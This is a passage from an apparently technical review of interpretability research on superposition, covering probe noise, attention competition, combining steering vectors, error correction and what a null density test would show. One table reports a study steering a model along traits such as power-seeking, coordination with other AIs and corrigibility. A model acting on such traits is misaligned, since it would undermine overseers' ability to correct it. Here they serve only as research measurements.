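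The same difficulty affects probes for long answers. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's answer is correct. A score of 1 means the probe ranks answers as well as possible, and 0 means its ranking is no better than chance. On datasets with short answers, a probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.63 when its training and test data came from the same dataset. It scored 0.46 after training on a mixture of other datasets, and between 0.26 and 0.35 when the training and test data differed more. On datasets with long answers, its score started at 0.32 and fell to between 0.03 and 0.12. Scores for Gemma-2-9B fell similarly on long answers.

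This may not be a density effect, even though a long answer might activate more features than a short one. The probe used activations averaged over all tokens of an answer, which should reduce any noise that varies independently from token to token. Only interference from features that persist through the answer, such as its subject, would survive. Averaging also made the probes more robust. On unfamiliar data they scored 0.27 across both models, compared with 0.20 using the last token alone, although the scores were almost equal on familiar data (0.58 and 0.57).

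The definition of a correct answer also mattered. Stacey and colleagues mostly used an automatic score of factual consistency, but in some experiments they had a language model judge the answers instead. On long biomedical answers, a probe trained on the consistency score reached 0.39 when tested on the same kind of data with the same score. A probe trained on the judge's ratings reached −0.08 on that test. The score dropped because the two kinds of label train the probe to predict different things. Interference from longer answers cannot explain the drop, since the activations were the same in both cases.

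Stacey and colleagues attribute the failures to a changing relationship between activations and correctness. When they trained and tested a new linear probe on each dataset, it still worked well, so the activations still contained the information. They also warn that their test sets differ in answer length, subject, diversity and difficulty at once. The result is therefore best described as distribution shift, but that doesn't identify which change in the activations made the probe fail.

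### More statements that compete for attention

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested five open models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on a retrieval task, using texts of equal length but different content. Each text contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to complete the same sentence at the end. The rest of the text was either neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or consisted of statements about other secret codes.

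Neutral text barely reduced accuracy, and Qwen2.5-1.5B was still at least 96% accurate with 32,000 tokens of it. When competing statements filled the same positions, its accuracy was between 11% and 21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. This supports treating length and density as separate variables.

Most of the drop in performance came from statements that gave a different code for the same noun. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was at least 97% without such a conflict and between 25% and 52% with one or more. Liu also inserted up to five statements about other nouns, and their number explained at most 0.3% of the variance in the loss (a measure of how much probability the model took away from the correct code). This small effect doesn't count against the density prediction, because the model may have ignored those statements, in which case their features were never active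 at the final token.

Competition in attention explains the failures best. Attention layers distribute a fixed total weight over the tokens of a text, so a statement that resembles the correct one can draw weight away from it. Over 126,473 trials, the share of attention that stayed on the correct statement explained 35% to 58% of the variance in the loss, depending on the model, while text length explained 2% to 8%. Once Liu had accounted for attention, the number of conflicts explained at most another 4%. But Liu did not intervene on attention, and describes the evidence as predictive rather than causal.

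The loss grew with the number of conflicting statements, but this growth does not confirm the predicted square-root law for interference. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, at 2,048 tokens, the loss was 1.37 with one conflicting statement, 2.24 with two, 2.48 with three, 2.71 with four, 3.26 with five and 3.45 with six or more. These values lie close to 1.4√n, where n is the number of conflicts, but 1.8 log(1 + n) fits nearly as well, and one might expect a logarithm if n + 1 statements share the attention equally. The loss is also a different quantity from the scatter of a linear readout, so even a perfect square-root fit would not have confirmed the prediction.

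Liu did not test a probe, but Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) did so on a related task in *Legible Failures*. Each of their prompts paired eight nouns with eight action words, followed by 64 random tokens and a request for the action paired with one of the nouns. They used a linear probe on the activations at the last token to identify the right action among 25 possible ones, and tested 16 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. When the model answered wrongly, the probe's median accuracy was 29%, compared with 12.5% for guessing at random among the eight actions in the prompt.

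For six models, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the fitted probe fixed and changed the "interference load", by which they mean distracting material in the prompt, not overlapping directions. They combined the probe's confidence with whether it agreed with the model's answer, and measured how much better this detected wrong answers than the model's own confidence did. The average advantage in AUC was 0.120 under the original conditions and 0.086 under the new load. New vocabulary and new filler prose reduced it less, to 0.110 and 0.104. They did not report the probe's error at each load.

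The probe's advantage fell under the new load in five of the six models, which is the direction the density prediction suggests. In the sixth, OLMoE-1B-7B, it rose from 0.018 to 0.085. However, the advantage can also shrink without the probe becoming noisier, if the model's own confidence becomes more informative or if the probe and the model start making the same mistakes. Ravulapalli and colleagues claim only that the fixed probe keeps an advantage when conditions change.

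A second experiment in the same paper used four pairs and no filler. On trials that the model got wrong, newly fitted probes were right 47% to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four actions. They did better than the probes for eight pairs, as one would expect if fewer active features mean less noise. However, the two experiments used different sets of models and separately fitted probes, and finding the right pair is easier in a shorter list. Ravulapalli and colleagues cite earlier work in which the mechanism that models use to find the pair became unreliable as the list grew. If the model failed to retrieve the right pair, the probe would have less to read at the last token even if no directions overlapped.

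A probe could help distinguish competition in attention from overlap. If attention brings less information about the correct statement to the final token, the average readings for different answers should move closer together. Noise from overlap should instead widen the scatter around each average while the averages stay apart. Neither study reports the gap between averages and the scatter separately, so the attention explanation remains better supported, since Liu has direct measurements for it.

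### How a probe responds to other properties

Few studies measure how much a probe for one property responds to another, which is the overlap that matters for the test. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports results from linear probes for several known concepts in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Probes on the middle layers classified texts almost perfectly by their own concept, but no better than chance by the other concepts.

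Two features can overlap even when a probe for one predicts the other at chance accuracy. Suppose legal content shifts a French probe's output from 0 to 0.1 on English texts. With a threshold of ½, the probe still labels every English text "not French", so its labels can't be used to detect legal content. But if six active features each raised the output by 0.1, it would reach 0.6 and the probe would label an English text French. Testing accuracy one concept at a time can therefore miss interference that becomes serious when many features are active together.

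*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) uses a more sensitive method. It edits the input text of frozen models and measures how much a readout's score changes with a named nuisance, a property the readout is not supposed to detect. It shows that a readout can have a perfect AUC even if the nuisance shifts its scores considerably, as long as every positive example still scores higher than every negative one. The study compares readouts of equal accuracy and tests whether their sensitivity to the nuisance persists when the nuisance is uncorrelated with the concept in the training data.

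These edits resemble the calibration step of the proposed test, but a density test would go on to combine many attributes in one text.

### Existing material for a direct test

The table shows which parts of the prediction each study touches.

| Study | Number of active features | Overlap | Error of a fixed readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Number of concepts varies in SCAN, but the score divides by it | Measured between concepts | Not measured; uses the model's errors |
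| Kramár and colleagues | Unknown; the text gets longer | Not measured | Measured for whole prompts |
| Stacey and colleagues | Unknown; answers differ in length and subject | Not measured | Measured for whole answers |
| Liu | Number of competing statements varies | Not measured | Not measured; uses the model's loss |
| Ravulapalli and colleagues | Load varies | Not measured | Measured only relative to the model's confidence |
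| *Decodability Is Not Validity* | One named nuisance changes | Estimated indirectly, from changes in the score | Measured as sensitivity to the nuisance |

Liu's released code and data would be a good starting point for a controlled test. They include the measurements from all 126,473 trials and the random seeds needed to regenerate the original texts. The models are small enough that Liu ran them on a workstation and a laptop graphics card. A researcher could rerun texts of equal length that contain zero to five statements about other nouns, record the activations at the final token, and apply one fixed probe, such as one for whether the noun in the question names a place. The researcher would first have to check that information from the added statements reaches the final token, since those statements barely affected the model's answers.

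The task of Ravulapalli and colleagues would make it easier to vary the load over a wide range. One could replace some of the noun–action pairs with filler of the same length and use the same probe on texts with two to eight pairs. Their 16 models are public and include five Pythia models with between 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters, so one could also use the same texts to test whether the noise falls with width. Because a longer list makes the pairing harder to retrieve, a property that doesn't depend on finding the right pair would be a better target for the probe than the paired action.

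Stacey and colleagues have released their training and test splits as a software library. One of their two main models is Llama-3.1-8B, for which a public SAE dictionary exists. A researcher could count the active dictionary entries at each token and check whether a fixed probe is noisier where the count is higher. This would need no new texts, but it would show only a correlation, because answers with more active entries also differ in subject and length. A simple property, such as the language of the text, would be a safer target for the probe than correctness, because correctness labels depend heavily on the scoring method.

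The Gemini probes are less useful to outsiders, because the model's activations are not public and part of the data comes from user traffic. Kramár and colleagues also tried their probe designs on open models with public datasets, which would be a better basis for comparing single-token readings.

A complete test would take the least compute on the SCAN networks, each of which was trained on a single consumer graphics card. Lu and colleagues say they will release their code once the review of their paper is complete. Someone could fit probes for "jump" and the other concepts and compare the probes' errors on every command with the computed interference. But these networks have at most 64 dimensions and a tiny vocabulary, so a positive result would not show whether interference is a large part of probe noise in a language model with thousands of dimensions.

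## Tests by steering and perturbation

Steering is an attractive test of superposition because the researcher adds directions to the activations and so knows exactly what changed, whereas in a probing study the researcher has to estimate which features a text activates. But the theory's prediction for steering differs from its prediction for probing. Adding several vectors at once also tends to increase the total strength of the intervention, which can damage a model's output even if no directions overlap.

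### What one added vector does to other readings

Suppose a researcher steers English texts towards French by adding a steering vector v of length 1, multiplied by a strength s. A "legal text" readout b then returns

b · (h + s v) = b · h + s (b · v)

Adding a steering vector shifts a linear probe's reading by the vector's strength times its overlap with the probe, regardless of the number of active features, k. With a strength of 4 and an overlap of 1/64, the shift is 0.0625 for both a simple sentence and a dense contract. The scatter caused by the text's own features stays the same because every reading moves by the same amount. At the layer where the researcher adds the vector, the shift in a linear readout should therefore not vary with density, even in a heavily superposed network.

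Density starts to matter in later operations such as normalisation, which weakens a fixed-strength steering vector on dense inputs. If k perpendicular features of strength 1 are active and the steering vector has strength 4, the total length is √(k + 16). The vector then makes up 4/√32 = 0.71 of the normalised activation at k = 16, but only 4/√272 = 0.24 at k = 256. Residual noise makes the difference smaller. With a noise standard deviation of 0.25 in each of 4,096 dimensions, the two shares are 0.24 and 0.17. Normalisation shrinks the intended effect and the side effects by the same factor, so steering becomes weaker on dense texts but no less precise.

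Later layers are also nonlinear, so the effect of steering on them depends on what the text already contributes. Ignoring normalisation, suppose that a later layer treats a text as legal if the legal reading exceeds ½, and that steering raises every such reading by 0.25. At k = 16, interference gives the readings a standard deviation of 0.0625, and steering raises the share of non-legal texts above the threshold from practically zero to 0.003%. At k = 256, the standard deviation is 0.25, and the share rises from 2.3% to 16%. Side effects on behaviour can therefore grow with density even though the shift in the linear reading does not.

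In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested whether steering one feature has larger side effects on features whose directions overlap more with it. In two small models, they looked for pairs of SAE entries with unrelated meanings but overlapping directions. Steering along one entry's direction moved the model's next-token predictions towards the other entry's tokens, and the effect was larger for pairs with more overlap. The relationship remained after they controlled for similarity in meaning, so related concepts are unlikely to explain it. This is good evidence that steering one feature affects others through overlap, but weaker evidence that the effect is proportional to overlap, because they tuned the steering strength separately for each intervention.

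### What several vectors should do

Adding n vectors at once raises k by n. If each vector has strength s and their overlaps with an unrelated readout are random, together the vectors shift that readout by about s√(n/d), where d is the number of dimensions. Sixteen perpendicular vectors of strength 4 in 4,096 dimensions produce a typical shift of 0.25, four times the shift from one vector.

But the sixteen vectors add up to a vector of length 16, and a single random vector of that length would also shift the readout by about 0.25. Side effects that grow with the number of vectors are therefore poor evidence of interference unless the total length stays constant.

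The vectors also affect one another. If two steering vectors have equal strength s and the cosine of the angle between them is c, adding both raises a reading along either one by s(1 + c), and their sum has length s√(2 + 2c). This lets us separate two explanations for a loss of steering quality. Interference should do the most harm when the vectors point in opposing directions, because they partly cancel, while excess strength should do the most harm when they point in similar directions, because their sum is longest.

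A third explanation is dilution. Many methods average the vectors or weaken them until the output is coherent again, which leaves less strength for each trait. If the length of their sum is fixed, each of two perpendicular vectors gets 71% of the strength it would have alone, and each of four gets 50%. Traits should then become less visible in the output even if the vectors don't overlap.

### Why combined vectors lose strength or coherence

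Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, found large losses from combining just two steering vectors. They computed vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as formal tone, rhyme and capital letters for emphasis. Each vector is the difference between the average activations with and without the preference. A language model rated how clearly the output showed each trait and how coherent it was, both from 0 to 100. For each vector, they chose the layer and strength that gave the highest trait score with average coherence of at least 75.

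Single vectors scored about 76 on Qwen2.5-7B and 72 on Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows what happened with two.

| Method | Qwen: change in trait score | Qwen: coherence | Llama: change in trait score | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the second vector perpendicular to the first, then add both | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Add the vectors at different layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
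| Average the vectors at their tuned strengths | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average unit-length vectors, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Average unit-length vectors, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

The first two methods add both vectors at or near full strength. The tuning had already traded coherence for trait expression down to the limit of 75, so adding a second vector could easily push coherence below it. Excess strength would therefore explain the low coherence. If overlap between the two vectors were the main problem, making them perpendicular should have helped, but this method did slightly worse than separate layers on Qwen and slightly better on Llama. This comparison is a weak test, however, because the two methods are identical whenever the vectors have different best layers.

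The methods that average unit-length vectors have the opposite problem, in that their output is mostly coherent but the traits are weak. Subbiah and colleagues set the strength of the average to twice the typical length of a steering vector. With two traits, each gets a push of about one vector length, which is the bottom of the range of one to five that they first searched for single vectors. With four traits, each gets half a length. The combined vector also shrinks, since the average of n perpendicular unit vectors has length 1/√n. This fits their observation that these methods became more coherent but expressed the traits less as traits were added. With four vectors, most of the methods they compared produced zero or negative trait expression on summaries and emails. Dilution can explain this result for the unit-length averages without any interference.

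Even single vectors often worked less well on summaries and emails than on the short questions used for tuning, but the vector for "tweet style" became more effective on both models. Density may have contributed to the declines, because a source document can activate many features and normalisation would then weaken the vector. Uniform weakening cannot explain the "tweet style" result, however. The researchers also used a different rating scale for the writing tasks.

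*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) measured the angles between steering vectors for five conversational tones in Llama-3.2-3B. The cosine was −0.45 (117 degrees) between "concise" and "expert", and 0.46 (63 degrees) between "casual" and "empathetic". By the formula above, adding both vectors of a pair at equal strength moves the activations along each direction 0.55 times as far as one vector alone for the first pair, and 1.46 times as far for the second. In magnitude, both cosines are almost thirty times the typical overlap between random directions in 4,096 dimensions. They probably reflect the meanings of the tones more than a shortage of dimensions, since expert answers tend to be long and casual answers tend to be friendly.

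Ghasemi and colleagues steered with every set of one, two or three tones and recalibrated the strength for each set, using the largest value that kept the output coherent. This largely rules out excess strength as an explanation. The average gain in tone score from adding the vectors still fell from 1.95 points with one tone to 0.66 with two and 0.27 with three, on a scale from 0 to 10, while coherence stayed between 86 and 88. If the scores were proportional to strength, dilution alone would predict gains of 1.38 and 1.13 for two and three perpendicular vectors. The additional loss could come from interference. But the scores are hard to compare, because the unsteered model averaged 3.80 in the tests with one tone and 5.06 in those with two. Every tone appears equally often in both sets of tests, so either the prompts or the ratings must have differed.

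The paper's own method, ORBIT, rotates the activations instead of adding to them. It takes the part of the activation vector that lies in the space spanned by the traits' directions and turns it towards a combined target without changing its length. The best version then adds a small push. This version raised the score by 0.88 points instead of 0.66 with two tones, and by 2.27 instead of 0.74 with two personality traits.

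Rotation leaves the overlap between the traits' directions in place, so this improvement does not show that interference caused the losses from addition. ORBIT's target is a weighted sum of those directions. With equal weights, the target's cosine with each of two traits is √((1 + c)/2), where c is the cosine between the two traits' directions. This is 0.52 for "concise" and "expert" but 0.85 for "casual" and "empathetic". ORBIT also acts at every layer and changes only tokens whose activations point away from a trait, and either difference could explain its advantage. Comparing results across the ten pairs of tones by the angle between their directions would give better evidence about interference.

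In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a comparison. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat on multiple-choice questions about traits such as seeking wealth or power. The score for a trait is the difference between the model's logits (its outputs before they are converted to probabilities) for the answer that shows the trait and the answer that doesn't. They changed the strength of a second steering vector and recorded how much the first trait's score varied.

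| Second trait, with wealth-seeking as the first | Cosine between vectors | Standard deviation of the wealth-seeking score |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 0.73 | 0.776 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.62 | 0.757 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.30 | 0.586 |
| Myopia (preferring short-term rewards) | 0.028 | 0.571 |

Interference predicts the order of the disturbances but not their sizes. If the disturbance were proportional to the cosine, the myopia vector should cause about 4% as much as the power vector, but it causes 74% as much. Most of the disturbance therefore has another source, plausibly excess strength, since the experiment used strengths up to twice the range in which single vectors worked well. The second vectors may also differ in length, and the cosine between two steering vectors is only a proxy for the overlap with whatever later layers read.

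A different experiment in the same paper gives better evidence for interference. Ogasawara and colleagues set the activation's position along each trait's direction to a target value instead of adding a fixed amount. If two directions overlap, setting the position along the second moves the activation away from its target along the first. For power-seeking and coordination, whose vectors have a cosine of 0.87, the power score varied by 1.49 when they set power first but by only 0.14 when they set it last. For wealth-seeking and myopia, the order made almost no difference (0.23 and 0.21). The targets were the same in either order, so excess strength is an unlikely explanation. The pattern has exceptions. The power-seeking and wealth-seeking vectors have a cosine of 0.73, but the order hardly affected the power score.

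To remove the dependence on order, they switch to coordinates in which every steering vector has its own axis, set all the values at once, and transform back. For strongly correlated traits, this reduced the average disturbance from 1.51 under ordinary addition to 0.83. However, adding an amount along one of the new axes and transforming back is algebraically the same as adding that multiple of the original vector. So the improvement must come from setting values instead of adding to them, or from different step sizes, rather than from the new axes.

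A test with three traits supports the same conclusion. When Ogasawara and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B for truthfulness, toxicity and bias together, the share of desired answers on a toxicity benchmark fell from 89% to 47%. Limiting each vector to the range of strengths where it worked best recovered most of the loss, bringing the share to 81%. Setting values raised it to 96%. Setting them in the new coordinates, which remove the overlap, gave no further improvement (95%).

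### How density affects the steering vector itself

Density can also make a steering vector worse before it is applied, because researchers compute the vector from texts that contain other features. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for properties of the example texts that predict how well a vector will work. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the squared length of the steering vector by the variance of the activations within the positive and the negative examples. The ratio's correlation with steerability was 0.76 across six models and 38 datasets.

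To see what the signal-to-noise ratio captures, they created synthetic activations with 512 to 5,120 dimensions and a known target direction. Each activation contained the target feature and k others, where k was 20, 40, 80 or 120. The target was stronger in the positive examples than in the negative ones by an average of Δ. They computed a steering vector from 400 pairs of examples and measured its cosine with the true direction. Over 6,000 runs, the ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with this cosine, −0.33 with k and −0.01 with the limit on overlap between features.

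A short calculation explains most of this. The average over n pairs contains the true difference, Δ, and a remnant of the other features that has not averaged out. The squared length of the remnant is about 2kq/n, where q is the mean squared strength of the other features. The cosine between the computed and the true direction is therefore approximately

Δ / √(Δ² + 2kq/n)

With the paper's settings and Δ = 1.2, the cosine falls from roughly 0.7 at k = 20 to 0.4 at k = 120. The correlation with k is modest partly because the experiment varied k by a factor of 6 but Δ² by a factor of 81.

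The formula doesn't contain the overlap, which fits the near-zero correlation. The remnant would be just as large if all features were perpendicular, so a vector computed from dense texts can be poor even without superposition. Using more pairs improves it. The synthetic experiment measured only how well the vector recovers the true direction and did not test steering. For a density test, the result suggests computing each steering vector once, from separate texts, and using the same vectors on sparse and dense inputs.

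Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that steering would remain partly unpredictable even with better vectors, because concepts must overlap once a model represents more than d independent ones.

From this they derive a geometry for each text. The axis is the vector from the text's current activations to activations that would fluently express the target concept. Many concepts contribute to this vector, and the parts of their contributions perpendicular to the axis cancel. A steering vector computed from other texts deviates from the axis and disturbs this balance. The deviation can help or hinder the concept depending on its direction in the plane around the axis, which is why the title refers to a cylinder. With more than d concepts, different mixtures can produce the same axis, so a researcher who knows the axis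 still cannot tell which deviations will help.

The experiments do not settle whether this overlap causes steering failures. With 100 concepts on two models, Gao and colleagues shrank the part of each steering vector that was perpendicular to the text's axis. It then took a higher steering strength to make the concept appear, and also to make the output break down. They attribute this to the special role of the perpendicular part. But shrinking that part also shortens the whole vector, and a shorter vector should need a higher steering strength to produce either effect. A fair comparison would rescale the vector to its original length.

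They also found that texts with similar axes did not respond at similar steering strengths (correlation −0.034). The hypothesis predicts this, but noise in measuring the strength at which a concept first appears would also produce it.

### Error correction

A model might remove much of the interference before it reaches the output. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) looked for signs of this in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They start from a theoretical argument by Hänni and colleagues (2024) that a network needs error correction if it computes with superposed features.

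Errors accumulate when one layer's output is the next layer's input. Suppose each of 32 layers adds independent interference of 0.125 to the French reading. Without correction, the typical error after the last layer is 0.125 × √32 = 0.71, which is enough to confuse an English text with a French one. If every layer resets small false readings to zero, the error stays near 0.125. The correction has to preserve real features while suppressing interference, so the network should be more sensitive to a push along a feature direction than to an equally large push in a generic direction.

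To test this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim changed the activations at an early layer and measured how far the activations near the end of the model moved. They rotated the activation vector towards a chosen direction and kept its length constant, so the response could not be caused by an increase in length. Small rotations had little effect, a pattern known as an activation plateau. They measured sensitivity by the angle at which the later response crossed a threshold.

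The candidate feature directions came mainly from pairs of sentences that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Others came from an SAE and from a method that searches for directions with large effects on later layers. The comparison directions were random directions and principal components (the directions along which activations vary most).

Feature directions might have large effects simply because they matter more, so the decisive comparison is between one candidate direction and a mixture of two. The researchers first made the two directions perpendicular. They then assumed that the response depends on the sum

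w₁|v₁|ᵖ + w₂|v₂|ᵖ

where v₁ and v₂ are the parts of the push along the two directions and w₁ and w₂ are the model's sensitivities to them. If p = 2 and the sensitivities are equal, the sum depends only on the length of the push, so a mixture has the same effect as a single direction. If p is larger, a mixture has less effect than an equally long push along one direction. A response with p = 2 also cannot single out more than d directions, whereas superposition requires the network to treat more than d as special.

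The fitted exponent was about 2.3 for directions from sentence pairs, and six models from different families gave similar results. The other candidates gave somewhat smaller values, still above 2, while random directions and principal components gave about 2. The difference is consistent but small. With p = 2.3, an equal mixture of two directions has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) = 1.05 times as long as a single direction to cross the threshold. Extrapolating the same rule to a push spread evenly over 64 features would give a factor of 1.31.

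Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that they cannot confirm or rule out feature-specific correction without knowing the model's true features. Steering with a direction doesn't prove that the model uses it as a feature. They also point out that plateaus may reflect general robustness learned in training. Alternatively, the model may return disturbed activations to the region where ordinary activations lie, without treating individual features differently. In preliminary experiments, searching for directions with the highest exponents turned up some that did not otherwise behave like features. Because the main experiments used prompts of only five tokens, it is unclear how well any correction would work on dense inputs.

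Error correction could keep interference from affecting a model's output even when a probe detects it. Suppose interference raises the French reading of an English contract to 0.25. A linear probe at that layer would measure the 0.25, but if a later layer ignores readings below ½, the model continues in English exactly as it would with a reading of zero. As density rises, the probe's noise can therefore grow steadily while the model's output stays the same, until some readings cross the threshold. Studies that measure only the steered output would miss this growth.

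### Crossing input density with the number of vectors

A better experiment would vary density and the number of vectors separately while holding the total strength constant. The researcher would prepare sparse and dense texts with the same target sentence, as in the probing test, and steer each with one, two, four or eight vectors, rescaling their sum to a fixed length, such as 4. If the vectors are perpendicular, each has strength 4 when used alone, 2 in a set of four and 1.4 in a set of eight.

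With random overlaps, the theory makes these predictions:

| Measurement | More vectors, same total length | Denser text, same vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of an unrelated linear readout at the same layer | Typical size stays the same | No change |
| Same shift after normalisation | Typical size stays the same | Smaller |
| Intended effect on the output | Weaker, because each vector is weaker | Weaker, because of normalisation |
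| Unintended effects on the output | Little change, or a decrease if the model corrects mixtures | Smaller through normalisation, but larger if the text already brings readings close to a threshold |

To measure dilution, the researcher also applies each vector alone at the strength it has in the set. To measure the effect of strength, the researcher keeps one vector and replaces the others with a single random vector of the same length as their sum. If the random vector damages the output as much as the vectors it replaced, the damage can be explained without overlap between particular features.

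The test for interference compares sets whose overlaps have the same sizes but different signs. Suppose one set contains the French vector, which doesn't overlap with the "legal text" readout, and three others with overlaps of 0.0625, 0.04 and 0.0225. At strength 2, the set shifts the legal reading by 2 × 0.125 = 0.25. In a second set, the three overlaps are 0.0625, −0.04 and −0.0225, so the shift is zero. Both sets contain four vectors and have the same total length, so neither dilution nor excess strength predicts a difference in how often the model treats the text as legal. The traits in the two sets should have equally little to do with law, or their meanings could explain a difference.

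In the earlier threshold example, the first set would make the model treat 16% of non-legal texts as legal at k = 256, and the second set would make it do so for 2.3%. About 70 texts per set would be enough to detect this difference with 80% power. At k = 16, both rates would be close to zero. Because normalisation weakens the vectors on dense texts, the researcher should repeat the experiment with the total length set to a fixed share of each text's activation length.

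The researcher should take readings at the layer where the vectors enter and at several later layers. At the entry layer, the difference between steered and unsteered readings of the same text equals strength times overlap by construction, so it checks only the implementation of the intervention. If the two sets still produce different readings a few layers later but the same output, the model has stopped using the difference somewhere between those layers and the output. Repeating the comparison on denser texts would show whether this protection fails as more features become active.

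## What a null result would and would not show

Suppose the density test finds that French readings scatter no more on texts with 100 active features than on texts with 50. The prediction has failed, but it depended on assumptions about the probe, the texts and the amount of data as well as the assumption of superposition. The null result shows only that at least one of these assumptions is false.

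### What has to be true for the noise to grow

For each assumption, the table lists a measurement that would suggest it was the one that failed. "Shift" means how much an attribute moves the French reading on separate calibration texts.

| Assumption | Evidence that it failed |
|---|---|
| Features are directions that add up | Two attributes together shift the reading by something other than the sum of their separate shifts |
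| The French readout overlaps with the added features | Every attribute's shift is close to zero, although random readouts scatter more on dense texts |
| Dense texts have more active features at the target token | Random readouts scatter no more on dense texts, and probes for the added attributes fail at that token |
| Features that occur together do not cancel | Single attributes shift the reading, but the shifts within each text add up to almost nothing |
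| Residual noise does not hide the interference | The intercept is large, and a slope appears in a narrower model or at much higher density |
| There are enough texts | The confidence interval for the slope contains both zero and the predicted value |

If features are not directions that add up, the noise might still grow with k, but the √k law would be no reason to expect that growth.

A confidence interval is more useful than a verdict of "no significant growth". In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions and residual noise of 0.25, the predicted slope is 0.00024 per feature. If 1,400 texts in each group give a slope of zero, the 95% interval is about ±0.00016, which excludes the prediction. With 100 texts in each group, the interval is about ±0.0006, which includes the prediction, so a slope of zero provides almost no evidence against it.

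Even in the larger test, a null result would only set an upper limit on interference. A slope at that limit, 0.00016, corresponds to a typical overlap of 0.013, compared with 0.016 for random directions, and interference would still account for about a fifth of the variance at k = 100. The researcher could conclude that interference is not the main source of noise in these readings, but not that it is absent.

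The checks in the table also rely on assumptions. For example, a probe for "handwritten" might fail at the target token because it was trained on too few examples, even though the feature is active there.

### Duhem, Quine and the missing planet

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this difficulty in the early twentieth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he argued that a hypothesis has observable consequences only when combined with others, such as beliefs about how the instruments work. When a prediction fails, a physicist learns that at least one of them is wrong, but "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed".

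Duhem's example was Foucault's comparison of the speed of light in air and in water. The particle theory of light implied that light travels faster in water, and Foucault found the opposite. Duhem thought this refuted the system of Newton and his followers as a whole, but not the basic idea that light consists of particles. Physicists could have built another particle theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had thought it worth the effort.

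The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument to all knowledge. People can keep any belief despite any observation if they change enough of their other beliefs, and in practice they prefer small changes to less central beliefs. If the slope is flat, a researcher committed to superposition could easily keep that belief by deciding that the added attributes never reached the target token, while a sceptic might see no reason to doubt that they did.

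Protecting a theory in this way is sometimes the right decision. When Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the mechanics and questioned whether there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also departed from its predicted orbit, astronomers postulated a planet called Vulcan between Mercury and the Sun. Nobody found it, and the anomaly had no satisfactory explanation until general relativity.

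A researcher who blames superposition for a probe's error can test that explanation by naming the unlisted feature that overlaps with the probe. Suppose a French probe reads about 0.3 on some English contracts, and the researcher suspects an overlap with "mentions Quebec". English recipes and football reports that mention Quebec should then also read about 0.3 too high. If they do, that supports the explanation, just as the discovery of Neptune supported the idea that an unseen planet was disturbing Uranus's orbit. Saying only that some feature of the contracts must overlap with the probe gives researchers nothing specific to look for.

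### Revisions that make new predictions

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a general way to tell good revisions from bad ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes his work as a radical revision of Karl Popper's criterion, which counts a theory as scientific only if observations could refute it. Lakatos objected that a naive version of this criterion makes much of the history of science look irrational, because many scientists kept hypotheses that, by that standard, they should have regarded as refuted.

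According to PhilPapers' *imre lakatos*, Lakatos held that scientists work in research programmes. Each programme has a hard core that its members do not give up and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they may revise. A revision makes theoretical progress if it leads to any new predictions, and empirical progress if observations confirm some of them. In *Science as Successful Prediction*, an extract from his own text, Lakatos accepts a theory "only if it leads to the discovery of novel facts". He called a programme degenerating when its revisions do not meet this standard.

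The hard core of the claim "the probe erred because of superposition" is that the network stores features as overlapping directions. If the slope is flat, a defender of this hard core could propose that the French readout happens to be perpendicular to the added attributes. This predicts shifts close to zero for those attributes and growing noise for readouts that do overlap with them. Alternatively, training may have made the contributions of attributes that often appear together cancel, in which case the noise should return when the researcher puts the same attributes into unusual combinations. A third defence is that the model had already corrected the interference, which predicts a slope at an earlier layer. All three would be theoretical progress because they make new predictions, and whether they are also empirical progress depends on the next experiment. The suggestion that unknown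 features cancelled the noise in these particular texts would not be progress, because it predicts nothing new.

The cylindrical representation hypothesis of Gao and colleagues is a published revision of this kind. They start from a version of linear representation in which researchers can make independent concepts perpendicular and then steer one without affecting the others. Because steering is less predictable than this implies, they allow concepts to overlap. The revision is theoretically progressive, since it implies a particular geometry around each text's axis. Its empirical progress is less clear, because noisy measurements could also explain the unpredictable steering strengths they found.

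### Which linear claims a null would damage

If the checks show that density varied, that the sample was large enough and that the French readout has no measurable overlap with the added features, then superposition does not explain this probe's errors on texts like these. That result would be compatible with linear representation, because French may have a direction that does not overlap with those features. Other features in the same network may still be heavily superposed.

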